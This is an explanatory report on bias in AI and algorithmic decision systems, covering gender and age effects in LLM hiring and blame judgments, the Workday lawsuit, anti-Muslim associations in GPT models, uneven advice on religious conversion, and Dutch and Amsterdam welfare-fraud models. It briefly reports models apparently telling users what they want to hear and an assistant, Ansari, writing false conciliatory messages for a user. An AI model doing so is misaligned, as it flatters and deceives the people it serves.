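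In conflicts between partners, the models fully blamed a male narrator about 23 percentage points more often than a female one. Every model had a gap, from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 points for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90% of the men and 68% of the women. Answers to men also contained about three more punitive words, while answers to women showed more empathy. The ratings seem sound, since 97.5% of the gaps kept their direction when GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the rater, and human readers agreed with the original ratings on roughly four pairs in five.

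The result is hard to interpret because all the couples were a man and a woman, so changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changed the wronged partner from a woman to a man. The models may have judged men more harshly, favored wronged women, or both. In a second set of stories about strangers and colleagues, only the narrator's gender changed, and the gap in full blame shrank to about 6 points. This smaller gap is better evidence of the effect of the narrator's gender alone, although the stories also differed in other ways.

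*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using 11,270 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each dispute in four versions, one for each combination of male and female for the person asking and the other party. Four models then judged who was at fault.

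The other party's gender affected the verdict more than the asker's. When the person asking was a woman instead of a man, the odds of blaming that person (the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame) fell by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. When the other party was a woman, those odds rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2. In one dispute, a man had refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed a poor investment. All four models excused him when the partner was a man, and three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

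A reaction to same-sex couples can't explain the pattern, because having a female partner increased the blame on women who asked as well as on men. Even a large change in the odds often left the verdict unchanged, because most disputes had a fairly clear answer. GPT-5 mini, which had the largest multiplier, changed its verdict in only 11% of comparisons, and 73% of those changes favoured women. Gender may decide a chatbot's answer in a close dispute, but most people would get the same verdict with the genders reversed.

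### Over-correction and its rivals

The usual explanation for these reversals is that post-training over-corrects for learned stereotypes, so the model ends up favouring the group those stereotypes disadvantaged. Gerszberg and colleagues describe this as speculation, and Hoffstedde and colleagues say their design can't show whether it is true. Differences between finished models fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the models also differ in data, size and age. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that models with a stronger preference for women tended to have a stronger preference for Black applicants, which also fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

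*How far can bias go?* (2024) examined the training data of an early version of the open model OLMo. The example answers used in post-training still referred to men more than women, by 61% to 39%. But post-training also used pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected, and the rejected answers contained more stereotypes. Learning to avoid those stereotypes may have led the model to mention women more often.

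Better evidence comes from testing one model before and after each training stage. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) did this in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They asked it to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high as before post-training once the model had trained on example answers, 2.8 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.1 times after training on tasks whose answers a program can check. If half of the workers in an occupation were women before post-training, odds 3.1 times as high would raise their share to about 76%.

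This shows that post-training changed the model's assumptions, but not that over-correction was the reason. Even before post-training, OLMo 3 assumed a worker was a woman more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of 84 occupations. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too few to explain the change. Those answers also linked most of the 15 occupations mainly to men. The odds of the model choosing a woman rose in the last stage too, although checkable tasks are unlikely to reward that choice. Some of the increase may be an unintended side effect.

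Some stereotypes also remained despite the higher share of women. Occupations that the original model associated with men still had a larger share of male characters than the others. When the researchers specified the worker's gender, post-training made the stories about men considerably more varied in content. Stories about women gained less variety at first and showed no significant gain after the later stages. A developer who only counted female characters would miss these differences. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar mismatch in other models, which gave neutral answers to direct questions about groups but still made stereotyped associations in indirect tests.

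GAMA-Bench gives mixed evidence on post-training. Si and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model before and after training it to follow instructions. In conflicts between partners, the gap between men and women in full blame grew from 7.5 to 25.6 percentage points. In public conflicts it grew only from 9.9 to 12.9 points, and the gap in punitive words shrank. The comparison is rough because models without post-training often give rambling answers. But the Qwen model already blamed men more before post-training, so post-training can't be the only cause.

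The over-correction theory has more trouble explaining the results for age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models with and without post-training. They showed each model a vacancy and two candidates, and varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and an age under 35 or over 45. The models with post-training were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants than the same models without it, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction. Discrimination against older workers is well known and often illegal, so over-correction should have made the models favor them.

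In OLMo 3, the change arose during training on example answers, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to choose candidates whose skills and experience matched the job. A model that gets better at assessing résumés might also learn to count an early graduation date against an applicant, for instance because the same job history is less impressive for someone who has had 20 more years to build it. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the result differs from that of Guilbeault and colleagues, whose older applicants had résumés showing longer careers.

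The models may also have learned to favour women from human writing. Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people tend to rate women more favourably than men on moral and social qualities, a pattern they call the "women-are-wonderful" effect. It can go together with the belief that women need protection, which is itself a stereotype. Even without any correction by its developers, a model that learned this would judge men harshly when their conduct affects a woman, as the models in the Reddit study did. The Reddit study did not test models before and after post-training, so its results don't separate the two causes.

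The tests comparing open models before and after post-training are good evidence that post-training changes how these models treat gender and age. The idea that it does so by over-correcting for old stereotypes is still a conjecture. For closed models such as GPT and Claude, outsiders don't have even this comparison.

### How an employer loses good candidates

Even a small bias can change who gets an interview, because employers usually pick from the top of a ranking. Suppose 500 men and 500 women of equal ability apply, and the employer interviews the 100 with the highest scores. If women get an extra 0.16 points, as on the Japanese résumés, and the scores vary about as much as they did there, roughly 55 women and 45 men get interviews. About five men lose their place to women whom an unbiased ranking would have put lower. A bias against older applicants works the same way.

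The employer loses little in this example, because the five men were close to the cut-off and the women who replace them are nearly as good. A larger bias would exclude better candidates. A model that also suggests salaries can harm the employer further, because a woman it ranks first may turn down the low offer it recommends.

The problem grows when many employers use similar models. Human recruiters have biases too, but these vary between firms, so an applicant whom one firm rejects unfairly may do well at the next. Bone and colleagues measured "systemic exclusion", or how often applicants were rejected across the models they tested. It rose from 5.6% of applicants for models without post-training to 17.3% for models with it. Much of the increase came from the models agreeing on who was qualified, which is useful to an employer. But the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined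 by race, gender and age, and age accounted for most of that difference.

Employers that use similar models also compete for the same applicants those models favour, which pushes up the wages they pay. A firm that judged older applicants fairly could hire good people its rivals had overlooked.

### The age claims in Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over age bias in hiring software is against Workday, an American company whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's AI recommendations discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four more applicants, all over 40, have joined him. They allege they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

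Workday did not employ any of them and says that it made none of the decisions. In July 2024 the court still let the case proceed, on the theory that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent, as Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* explains. On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Mobley had proposed a group of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and had not been recommended, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* from Mealey's.

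The central question is disparate impact, so the applicants must show that the software disadvantaged older people, but not that anyone intended it to. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the judge left Workday free to argue later that the applicants' situations were too different for a joint case.

Workday made that argument on 10 November 2026, after more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two court filings. In one, Workday asks the judge to break up the age collective, saying that for the great majority of members there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. In the other, it opposes nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. It points out that each employer decides whether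 to switch the features on and whom to reject.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that did not. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used, so their accounts can't show whether the features made rejection more likely. That would require comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, including those who were hired.

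That comparison may be difficult. According to Workday, the data it handed over contain no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age. Graduation dates could serve as a proxy if the résumés are available. The research on chatbots can't replace the comparison, because it tested general-purpose language models, not Workday's features.

The court has not yet decided whether the software disadvantaged older applicants. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

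## Religion: violent associations, uneven advice and weaker knowledge

Post-training has reversed some gender stereotypes in language models but has had mixed results on religion. Early models often wrote stories in which Muslims committed violence, and attempts to stop this only partly worked. Current models give uneven advice to people thinking of changing their faith, and they seldom mention religion when answering personal questions. They also make more mistakes about religion in some languages than in others.

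### How a religion becomes linked to violence

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text. If "bomb" or "attack" often appears near a certain word, the model gives violent words a higher probability when that word appears in its input. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) points out that developers can't shape these associations by hand because there is too much text. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was trained on more than 570 gigabytes of text.

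News coverage can create such a link without a single false or insulting sentence. Suppose two religions each have a million followers, and ten followers of each commit an attack. If newspapers publish 30 stories about each attack by the first group and 5 about each attack by the second, the training text will contain 300 violent stories about the first religion and 50 about the second. The model will link the first religion to violence much more strongly, although the followers of both are equally violent. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, suggest that something similar happened with Muslims. Citing earlier research on news coverage, they note that a biased source may share violent content about Muslims more often without ever calling them violent.

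The amount of training text can also create an association. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported that GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, strongly associated the word "God" with Christianity, possibly because its training data contained more Christian text than text from other religions.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3 the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Violent language appeared in 66 of the completions, compared with about 15% when the prompt named Christians. The weapons and settings varied, so the model wasn't just repeating headlines. When asked to complete an analogy with "Muslim", it answered "terrorist" 23% of the time. The most common stereotype they report for Jews, "money", appeared in 5% of answers.

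The 66% probably overstates how often GPT-3 described Muslims as violent. The researchers counted any completion containing a word from a list that included "shot", so a story about a shot of vodka would have counted, as would one in which Muslims were the victims. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, read the violent completions from their own later experiments and found that in 27% of them the people named in the prompt had not committed the violence. But such completions appeared for every religion, so they are unlikely to explain the large gap between Muslims and Christians.

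Putting a compliment such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt reduced the share of violent completions to 46% on average across 50 adjectives, and to 20% for the six most effective. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well because it turned the story towards money. The compliments seem to have worked more by changing the subject than by weakening the association between Muslims and violence.

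A model that associates Muslims with violence is risky for any institution that handles news. Stanford HAI's *Rooting Out Anti-Muslim Bias in Popular Language Model GPT-3* (2021) gives the example of a program that summarises an article about Muslim victims of violence and names them as the perpetrators. A newspaper would have to check every summary, which would remove much of the reason for using the program.

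OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers, partly to reduce toxic and biased text, and called the result InstructGPT. Hemmatian and Varshney tested it in preregistered experiments, meaning they committed to a plan before collecting results. They gave it 600 prompts that named Muslims, Christians or Hindus and counted only completions in which the person in the prompt committed a violent crime. They found 5, all about Muslims.

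They then replaced the religious labels with invented but typical names, such as Ayman Elamin. Across 480 prompts, the model described 18 violent crimes for Muslim names, 8 for Christian names and 4 for Hindu names. If each religion supplied a third of the prompts, the rates were about 11%, 5% and 2.5%. The retraining had apparently weakened the link between violence and the word "Muslim" more than the link with names that only suggest the religion. Bombs and terrorism appeared only in stories about Muslims, while armed robbery was about equally common for all three groups. The counts are small, but the names of Muslim celebrities produced half as many violent stories as ordinary Muslim names, which suggests that what a model has learned about a person can partly displace the stereotype.

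When Hemmatian and colleagues repeated the experiments with ChatGPT, its bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's if the prompt named the religion, but violent completions were about as common in both models if the prompt used names typical of the religion. ChatGPT's bias was still weaker than in the original GPT-3 study, partly because the new study defined violence more strictly. Post-training can therefore reduce an association in one model, but the next version may not keep the improvement.

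### Later tests of the association

A model's religious bias can depend on the task, as with hiring scores and salary advice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-3.5-turbo decided on loan applications. Most of the differences involving Muslims were small and in their favour, possibly because developers had trained the model to be fair in financial decisions.

More recently, *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) asked four models to write debates between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one about terrorism, religion, women's rights or backwardness. The model had to choose both experts' origins from a list of Westerners, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. Each model answered 8,400 prompts, spread across seven languages, three times with the list in a different order, for a total of 100,800 debates. In English, the models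 gave Arabs the stereotyped role in 89% to 99.5% of debates on terrorism and 95% to 99.8% of those on religion, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

These figures show a strong association, but they don't show that the models would produce it unprompted. The prompt asks for a stereotyped group, and a model that has only learned which groups people stereotype would make the same choice. Saeed and colleagues reply that the models went on to write detailed, hostile arguments for the chosen group, and that the choice changed with the language. Llama 3, for example, gave the stereotyped role in religious debates to Arabs 95% of the time in English, but to Indians 62% of the time in Hindi. Knowledge of local stereotypes could also explain this. A prompt that labels the speakers "Expert A" and "Expert B" would be a better test, which the researchers leave to future work. The benchmark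 also measures religion only indirectly, since many Arabs are Christians and most Muslims are not Arabs.

The researchers conclude that bias grows sharply in languages with little training text, but only some of their results support this. GPT-4o gave Africans the stereotyped role in 58% of the English debates on backwardness and in 77% of those in Nigerian Pidgin. In the debates on terrorism, however, all four models gave Arabs the stereotyped role slightly less often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. A teacher who asked these four for a debating exercise about terrorism would nearly always have received one with an Arab defending the extremists.

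### Advice on joining and leaving a faith

In May 2026 a group of four religious universities published tests of newer models. Its members are Brigham Young University (BYU), which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, Baylor University (Baptist), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish). These universities have an interest in how models treat religion, so their methods deserve close scrutiny.

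Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested 20 models on 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism. A simulated user told the model that they had belonged to one of these all their life and felt drawn towards another, and asked for its thoughts. Covering all 182 possible switches with each model produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). In a check on 28 answers, 88% of its ratings were within a point of the human raters' consensus.

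Each religion has two scores. The joining score is the average rating of the answers to people who want to join it, and the leaving score is the average for people who want to leave it. The difference shows which way the model leans:

preference for a religion = joining score − leaving score

If a model's answers average 4.8 for joining a religion and 3.9 for leaving it, its preference for that religion is +0.9. Every answer counts towards one religion's joining score and another's leaving score. A model's 14 preferences therefore always add up to zero, so on this measure it can't favour one religion without disfavouring another.

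On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. Random variation alone would give every model some asymmetry, so the most convincing results are those on which the models agree. All 20 favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher. Models generally supported people who wanted to become atheists, but atheism still ranked low because they gave even more support to atheists who wanted to become religious.

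The average scores across models for joining and leaving were about equal for Muslims, Hindus, Jews and Buddhists. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, but GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it, so their preferences cancelled out in the average. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of faith, while the others tended to encourage it, perhaps because language models often agree with whatever the user seems to want. Grok 4.20 had by far the strongest preferences. According to BYU, it favoured Catholics and Protestants and disfavoured Hindus, Bahá'ís and Jehovah's Witnesses. It was less favourable to Bahá'ís than the models were on average.

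Israelsen and colleagues don't treat every asymmetry as a bias, because some religions don't accept converts and some demand much more of their members than others. When a simulated Protestant felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 warned of strict authority, pressure to conform and the shunning of people who leave, as a careful human adviser might. The researchers take no position on whether a model should encourage or discourage conversion, but they want it to be consistent.

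Real differences between religions can't explain all of the uneven advice, though. Gemini encourages conversion to Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 discourages it. Facts about Buddhism can't justify both responses, so at least one of the models has a bias that the religion itself doesn't explain. The researchers suspect that post-training causes such differences, but they did not compare models before and after it.

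The advice believers get therefore depends on which company's chatbot they use. Few of the answers openly told anyone what to do, but a person who is unsure may still be swayed when a model mentions the drawbacks of joining one faith and the beauty of another. A university or hospital that offered a chatbot to people with spiritual questions couldn't promise them equal treatment, and it would have to test the model it had chosen.

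### Answers that leave religion out

The same group of universities also studied how often models mention religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions that did not mention religion, on matters such as grief, marriage, honesty and the meaning of life. Only about 8% of the answers referred to any religion, religious practice or religious leader.

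For comparison, 1,125 Americans rated how much they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that on grief and loss, people expected a reference to religion 59% of the time and the models made one 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% on family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% on personal ethics.

The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, not an answer from a chatbot, and the average rating was close to "maybe". The scoring also looks strict in places, since one answer that the paper presents as containing no religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

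It is also unclear which kinds of questions models are most likely to answer without mentioning religion. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention it more readily in answers to abstract questions than to practical ones, such as those about grief. But grief had the highest rate of religious answers in the figures Axios published, and one of the highest in the paper's own results by theme.

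Leaving religion out can still make a model less useful. A bereaved person may get the name of a therapist but no reminder that their congregation could help with the funeral. A hospital using such a model to support grieving families might find that it seldom referred anyone to the chaplain. The researchers found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave, so the omission may be an unplanned result of training.

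A secular default is defensible, however. A model usually doesn't know what the user believes, and an unrequested suggestion to pray could feel like an attempt to convert them. Expecting religion in an answer is also different from wanting or needing it. One of the questions was how old the universe is, and GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years. The paper treats the lack of creation stories as an omission, but many religious people would consider the answer complete.

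Wingate and colleagues acknowledge the risk of proselytising but argue that secular advice isn't automatically neutral. They don't ask for religion in every answer, so a model could mention religious support as one option or ask whether the user wants a religious perspective.

Users can also tell the model what they believe, and this seems to help a great deal. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested eight systems on 140 dilemmas, such as how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for one's work. Two other models scored the advice against Islamic texts, from −1 for harmful to +1 for excellent, after the user had pushed back once. When the user didn't mention a religion, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Gemini 3.5 Flash −0.26. When the user said they were a practising Muslim, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.28. The scale measures how well advice fits one religion's teaching, so a low score doesn't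 mean the advice was bad for everyone. The improvement shows that these models could give advice suited to Muslims but didn't do so by default.

### Knowledge of religious law

Advice that fits a believer's religion can still be factually wrong. Sunni Muslims follow four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which sometimes disagree on rulings. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools approve of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, but the other two do not. A model that mixes up the schools can give a believer a real ruling that their own school rejects.

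*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called FiqhQA to measure this. It has 120 questions about worship, marriage and similar matters from an Islamic legal encyclopedia, with each school's answer in Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models, was fully correct on 46% of the English questions but only 28% of the Arabic ones, even though the source was Arabic. It was completely wrong about equally often in both languages (17% and 19%), so most of the drop came from answers that were only partly right. Some of these may have been better than their scores suggest, because the scoring could mark an answer down for adding relevant information.

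In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of questions about the Hanafi school and 37% of those about the Maliki school. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar gap. The researchers suspect that the web contains more Hanafi material. Another possible cause is the answer key. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so the other schools' entries may contain more mistakes, which would lead the test to mark some good answers as wrong. Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, did no better on the Hanafi school than on the Maliki one, which suggests that the answer key isn't the whole explanation.

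Atif and colleagues repeated a tenth of the questions with an instruction to say "I don't know" in case of doubt, since a believer who gets that answer can ask a scholar instead. GPT-4o never gave it in English, and 45% of its answers were wrong. Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got nearly all the rest right. That is safer, but a model that declines so many questions isn't much use, and without the warning Gemini had been at least partly right on about three quarters of the Arabic questions. Stronger warnings made GPT-4o more cautious, but Fanar still answered 96% of the English questions and was wrong on more than half.

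These models are now old, and newer ones have more knowledge but still make mistakes. Kadous and Olsen cite a 2026 test of Islamic law in which the best model was right 68% of the time and made things up in 21% of cases. Giving a model access to religious texts doesn't fully solve the problem. Kadous and Olsen describe a user who wanted to reconcile two estranged siblings by telling each one kind words that the other had never said. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, found a genuine saying that permits some untruths for the sake of peace, praised the plan and wrote the false messages. Because the saying is genuine, an ordinary user would find this mistake harder to notice. A mosque that offered such an assistant would still need a scholar to check its answers.

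### One faith as the default in Bengali

More than 270 million people speak Bengali, but models have relatively little Bengali text to learn from. In *BIICK-Bench*, a test of basic Islamic beliefs in Bengali, 14 small open models scored between 0% and 64%. Larger models would probably do better.

In *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?*, Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) tested models in Bengali and English, using three kinds of prompt in each language. Their dataset, BRAND, has more than 2,400 entries about Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism and Islam. The models were more accurate in English. In both languages they tended to name Islam even when a question applied to all four religions, and this tendency was stronger in Bengali. For instance, all four religions condemn lying, but a model may present this as an Islamic rule.

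This "bias toward Islam" does not necessarily benefit Muslims, because a model that connects neutral rules with Islam may also connect harmful practices with it. The model overlooks Hindu, Buddhist and Christian traditions or describes them too simply.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in the training data. Most Bengali speakers are Muslims, so the religious text available in Bengali may be mostly Islamic, and a model could learn to treat the language as a sign of the user's religion. This would resemble the change in the Hindi debates, where Llama 3 switched from Arabs to Indians. A school in Bangladesh or West Bengal that used such a model for lessons on religion could teach Hindu children that rules from their own tradition belong to Islam.

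## Skewed labels and stand-in variables: ethnicity, nationality and caste

A model that takes a question in Bengali as a sign that the user is Muslim is using language as a stand-in for religion. Other details can stand in for ethnicity, nationality or caste. In systems used to detect benefit fraud, this problem often combines with skewed training records. An office finds fraud only where it looks, so its records partly reflect whom it suspected. Both problems affected a Dutch system for checking childcare benefits, and Amsterdam later struggled with them when it tried to build a fair model for welfare applications.

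### Offices find fraud where they look

Suppose a benefits office pays 10,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B, and 5% of each group commit fraud. The office checks 1,000 randomly chosen people in A and 4,000 in B, and makes no mistakes. It finds 50 fraudsters in A and 200 in B. The fraud rate in its records is now four times as high for group B (2%) as for group A (0.5%), even though the true rate is the same in both.

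If developers train a model on these records and count everyone unchecked as honest, it will rate people in B as four times as risky. This is label bias, because the label "honest" is wrong for 450 people in A but only 300 in B. If the office then divides its next 5,000 checks in proportion to recorded fraud, it will again check 1,000 people in A and 4,000 in B, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones. As with the mislabelled X-rays, testing the model on the same records won't reveal the problem.

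The imbalance doesn't help the office catch more fraudsters. With equal fraud rates, 5,000 checks find about 250 however the office divides the checks between A and B. But 3,800 honest people in B are checked, compared with 950 in A.

Training only on people the office has checked would solve the problem in this example, because 5% of the checked people in each group were fraudsters. It works less well if officials check group A at random but group B only when something looks odd, since fraud will then be more common among the checked people in B. It also fails if officials call the same irregularity a slip in one group and fraud in the other.

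### Deleting nationality leaves its stand-ins

An office worried about discrimination may delete nationality from its data, but other variables can stand in for it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are foreign nationals, and 80% of them speak a foreign language at home, compared with 5% of citizens. That makes 160 foreign nationals and 40 citizens, so four in five of the people who speak a foreign language at home are foreign nationals. If the labels are skewed against foreign nationals, a model trained without nationality will apply much of the same penalty to everyone in this group, including the 40 citizens. Adding postcode and surname would make the model's predictions of nationality more accurate still.

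Governments use stand-in variables. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a welfare system in a major European city that scored people on the languages they spoke, their relationships and their mental health history. According to the Dutch government, parliament asked for a tax office study to cover selection by postcode, surname and IP address.

Deleting every proxy is rarely practical, because many also have a legitimate use. A long journey to a nursery might predict mistakes in anyone's application but also be more common among foreign nationals. Deleting nationality also makes bias harder to detect, since testers need to know who belongs to which group.

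### How the Dutch childcare model scored parents

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the money. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, used a "risk classification model" to choose which new applications and changes its staff should check by hand.

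The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) described the model in detail in a letter to parliament, as did the data protection authority's investigation, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on thousands of past applications labelled correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. The better an indicator separated incorrect applications from correct ones, the more it counted. For example, staff had often found mistakes by parents who paid only a small share of the costs themselves, so a small share could add a lot to the score.

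Once a month, the model gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. The model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with a second nationality as Dutch. A scorecard from May 2018 appears to add 8 points for applicants who were not Dutch or whose nationality was unknown, and to subtract 1 point for Dutch citizens.

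The ministry gives two reasons for including citizenship. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names, and staff had noticed that foreign applicants sometimes struggled with applications and made more mistakes. The second reason supports helping these applicants at least as much as suspecting them.

The labels first came mainly from applications that staff had chosen to check, and later also from ones the model had selected. The office added some randomly chosen applications, which should have limited the distortion. Citizenship counted for less as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreign nationals, and in October 2018 the office removed it from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. This correction was possible because the model learned from checked applications and didn't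 count unchecked ones as correct.

Other label errors were harder to correct. The ministry admits that the office wrongly reduced benefits when parents failed to send documents or when staff didn't record them properly. Checked applications went back into the training data, so some of these correct applications may have been labelled incorrect. Parents who found the paperwork difficult would then have looked riskier than they were.

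### From a high score to a debt

According to the ministry, a high score delayed payment of a new benefit, sometimes by several months, and held back any increase in an existing one. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the effect more broadly as a suspension of payments. A high score was not proof of fraud, and the officials who checked an application saw neither its score nor the reasons for it, so they could not tell a parent what had raised suspicion.

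The worst harm came from the rules that officials then applied. A missing signature or a late payment to the nursery could force a family to repay all the benefits it had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Some families were evicted, and some couples divorced under the strain. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Amnesty blames strict laws and officials' own decisions as well as the model.

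The model was meant to predict mistakes, but officials treated many mistakes as fraud, so even an accurate prediction could lead to a false accusation.

Officials also searched for fraud by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Their own quick scan found no link between nationality and misuse of the benefit, and suggested that a shared location was a more likely connection.

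### What the Dutch inquiries found

In July 2020 the data protection authority found the citizenship indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign nationals who live legally in the Netherlands can receive the benefit, so the authority considered legal residence a better guide to entitlement than citizenship. It did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. That December, a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), which led the cabinet to resign. The inquiry examined the harsh treatment of parents, but its remit did not include risk profiles that used nationality.

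The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then compared parents of Dutch and foreign descent, and Equinet, a European network of equality bodies, published the results. The odds that the model would select a parent were 8.4 times as high for those of foreign descent in 2014, and 5.7 times as high in 2018. If both groups had been the same size, about 89 of every 100 parents selected in 2014 and 85 of every 100 in 2018 would have been of foreign descent.

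The 2018 figure suggests that proxies accounted for much of the gap. By then citizenship had little influence on the score, and the office removed it that autumn, but most of the gap remained. The thousand highest scores went disproportionately to single parents, city residents and families with incomes under €20,000, as well as to foreign nationals. Any of these traits could partly stand in for foreign descent.

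Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in how often people made mistakes. The institute's comparison did not adjust for income or family size, so it can't show how much of the gap was unjustified. The ministry says part of the pattern arises because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but it doesn't rule out bias.

The institute considered the gap large enough to presume discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to the tax authority, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the government had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment by the way it used data to fight fraud, and warned that the underlying causes remained. In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to halt data-driven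 fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

Denmark has used nationality in a similar way, in an algorithm that looks for people who have moved abroad while still receiving Danish benefits (Fortune, 2024). Amnesty found that 90% of the cases officials opened because of the algorithm did not involve fraud. This means officials investigated many innocent people partly because of their nationality. The figure doesn't prove discrimination, since any search for a rare offence produces many false alarms.

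### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted a model that would let it investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city gave journalists its code and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. The journalists published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

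The model, called Smart Check, used 15 variables to predict whether an application was worth investigating. None was nationality, ethnicity or gender, but the developers knew that some might be proxies for these. The training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that "worth investigating" was partly a matter of opinion. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

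The first version flagged 53% of foreign applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants whose cases were not worth investigating, it wrongly flagged 44% of the foreign applicants and 26% of the Dutch. The published rates also imply that it missed about 56% of the Dutch applicants whose cases were worth investigating and 41% of the foreign ones.

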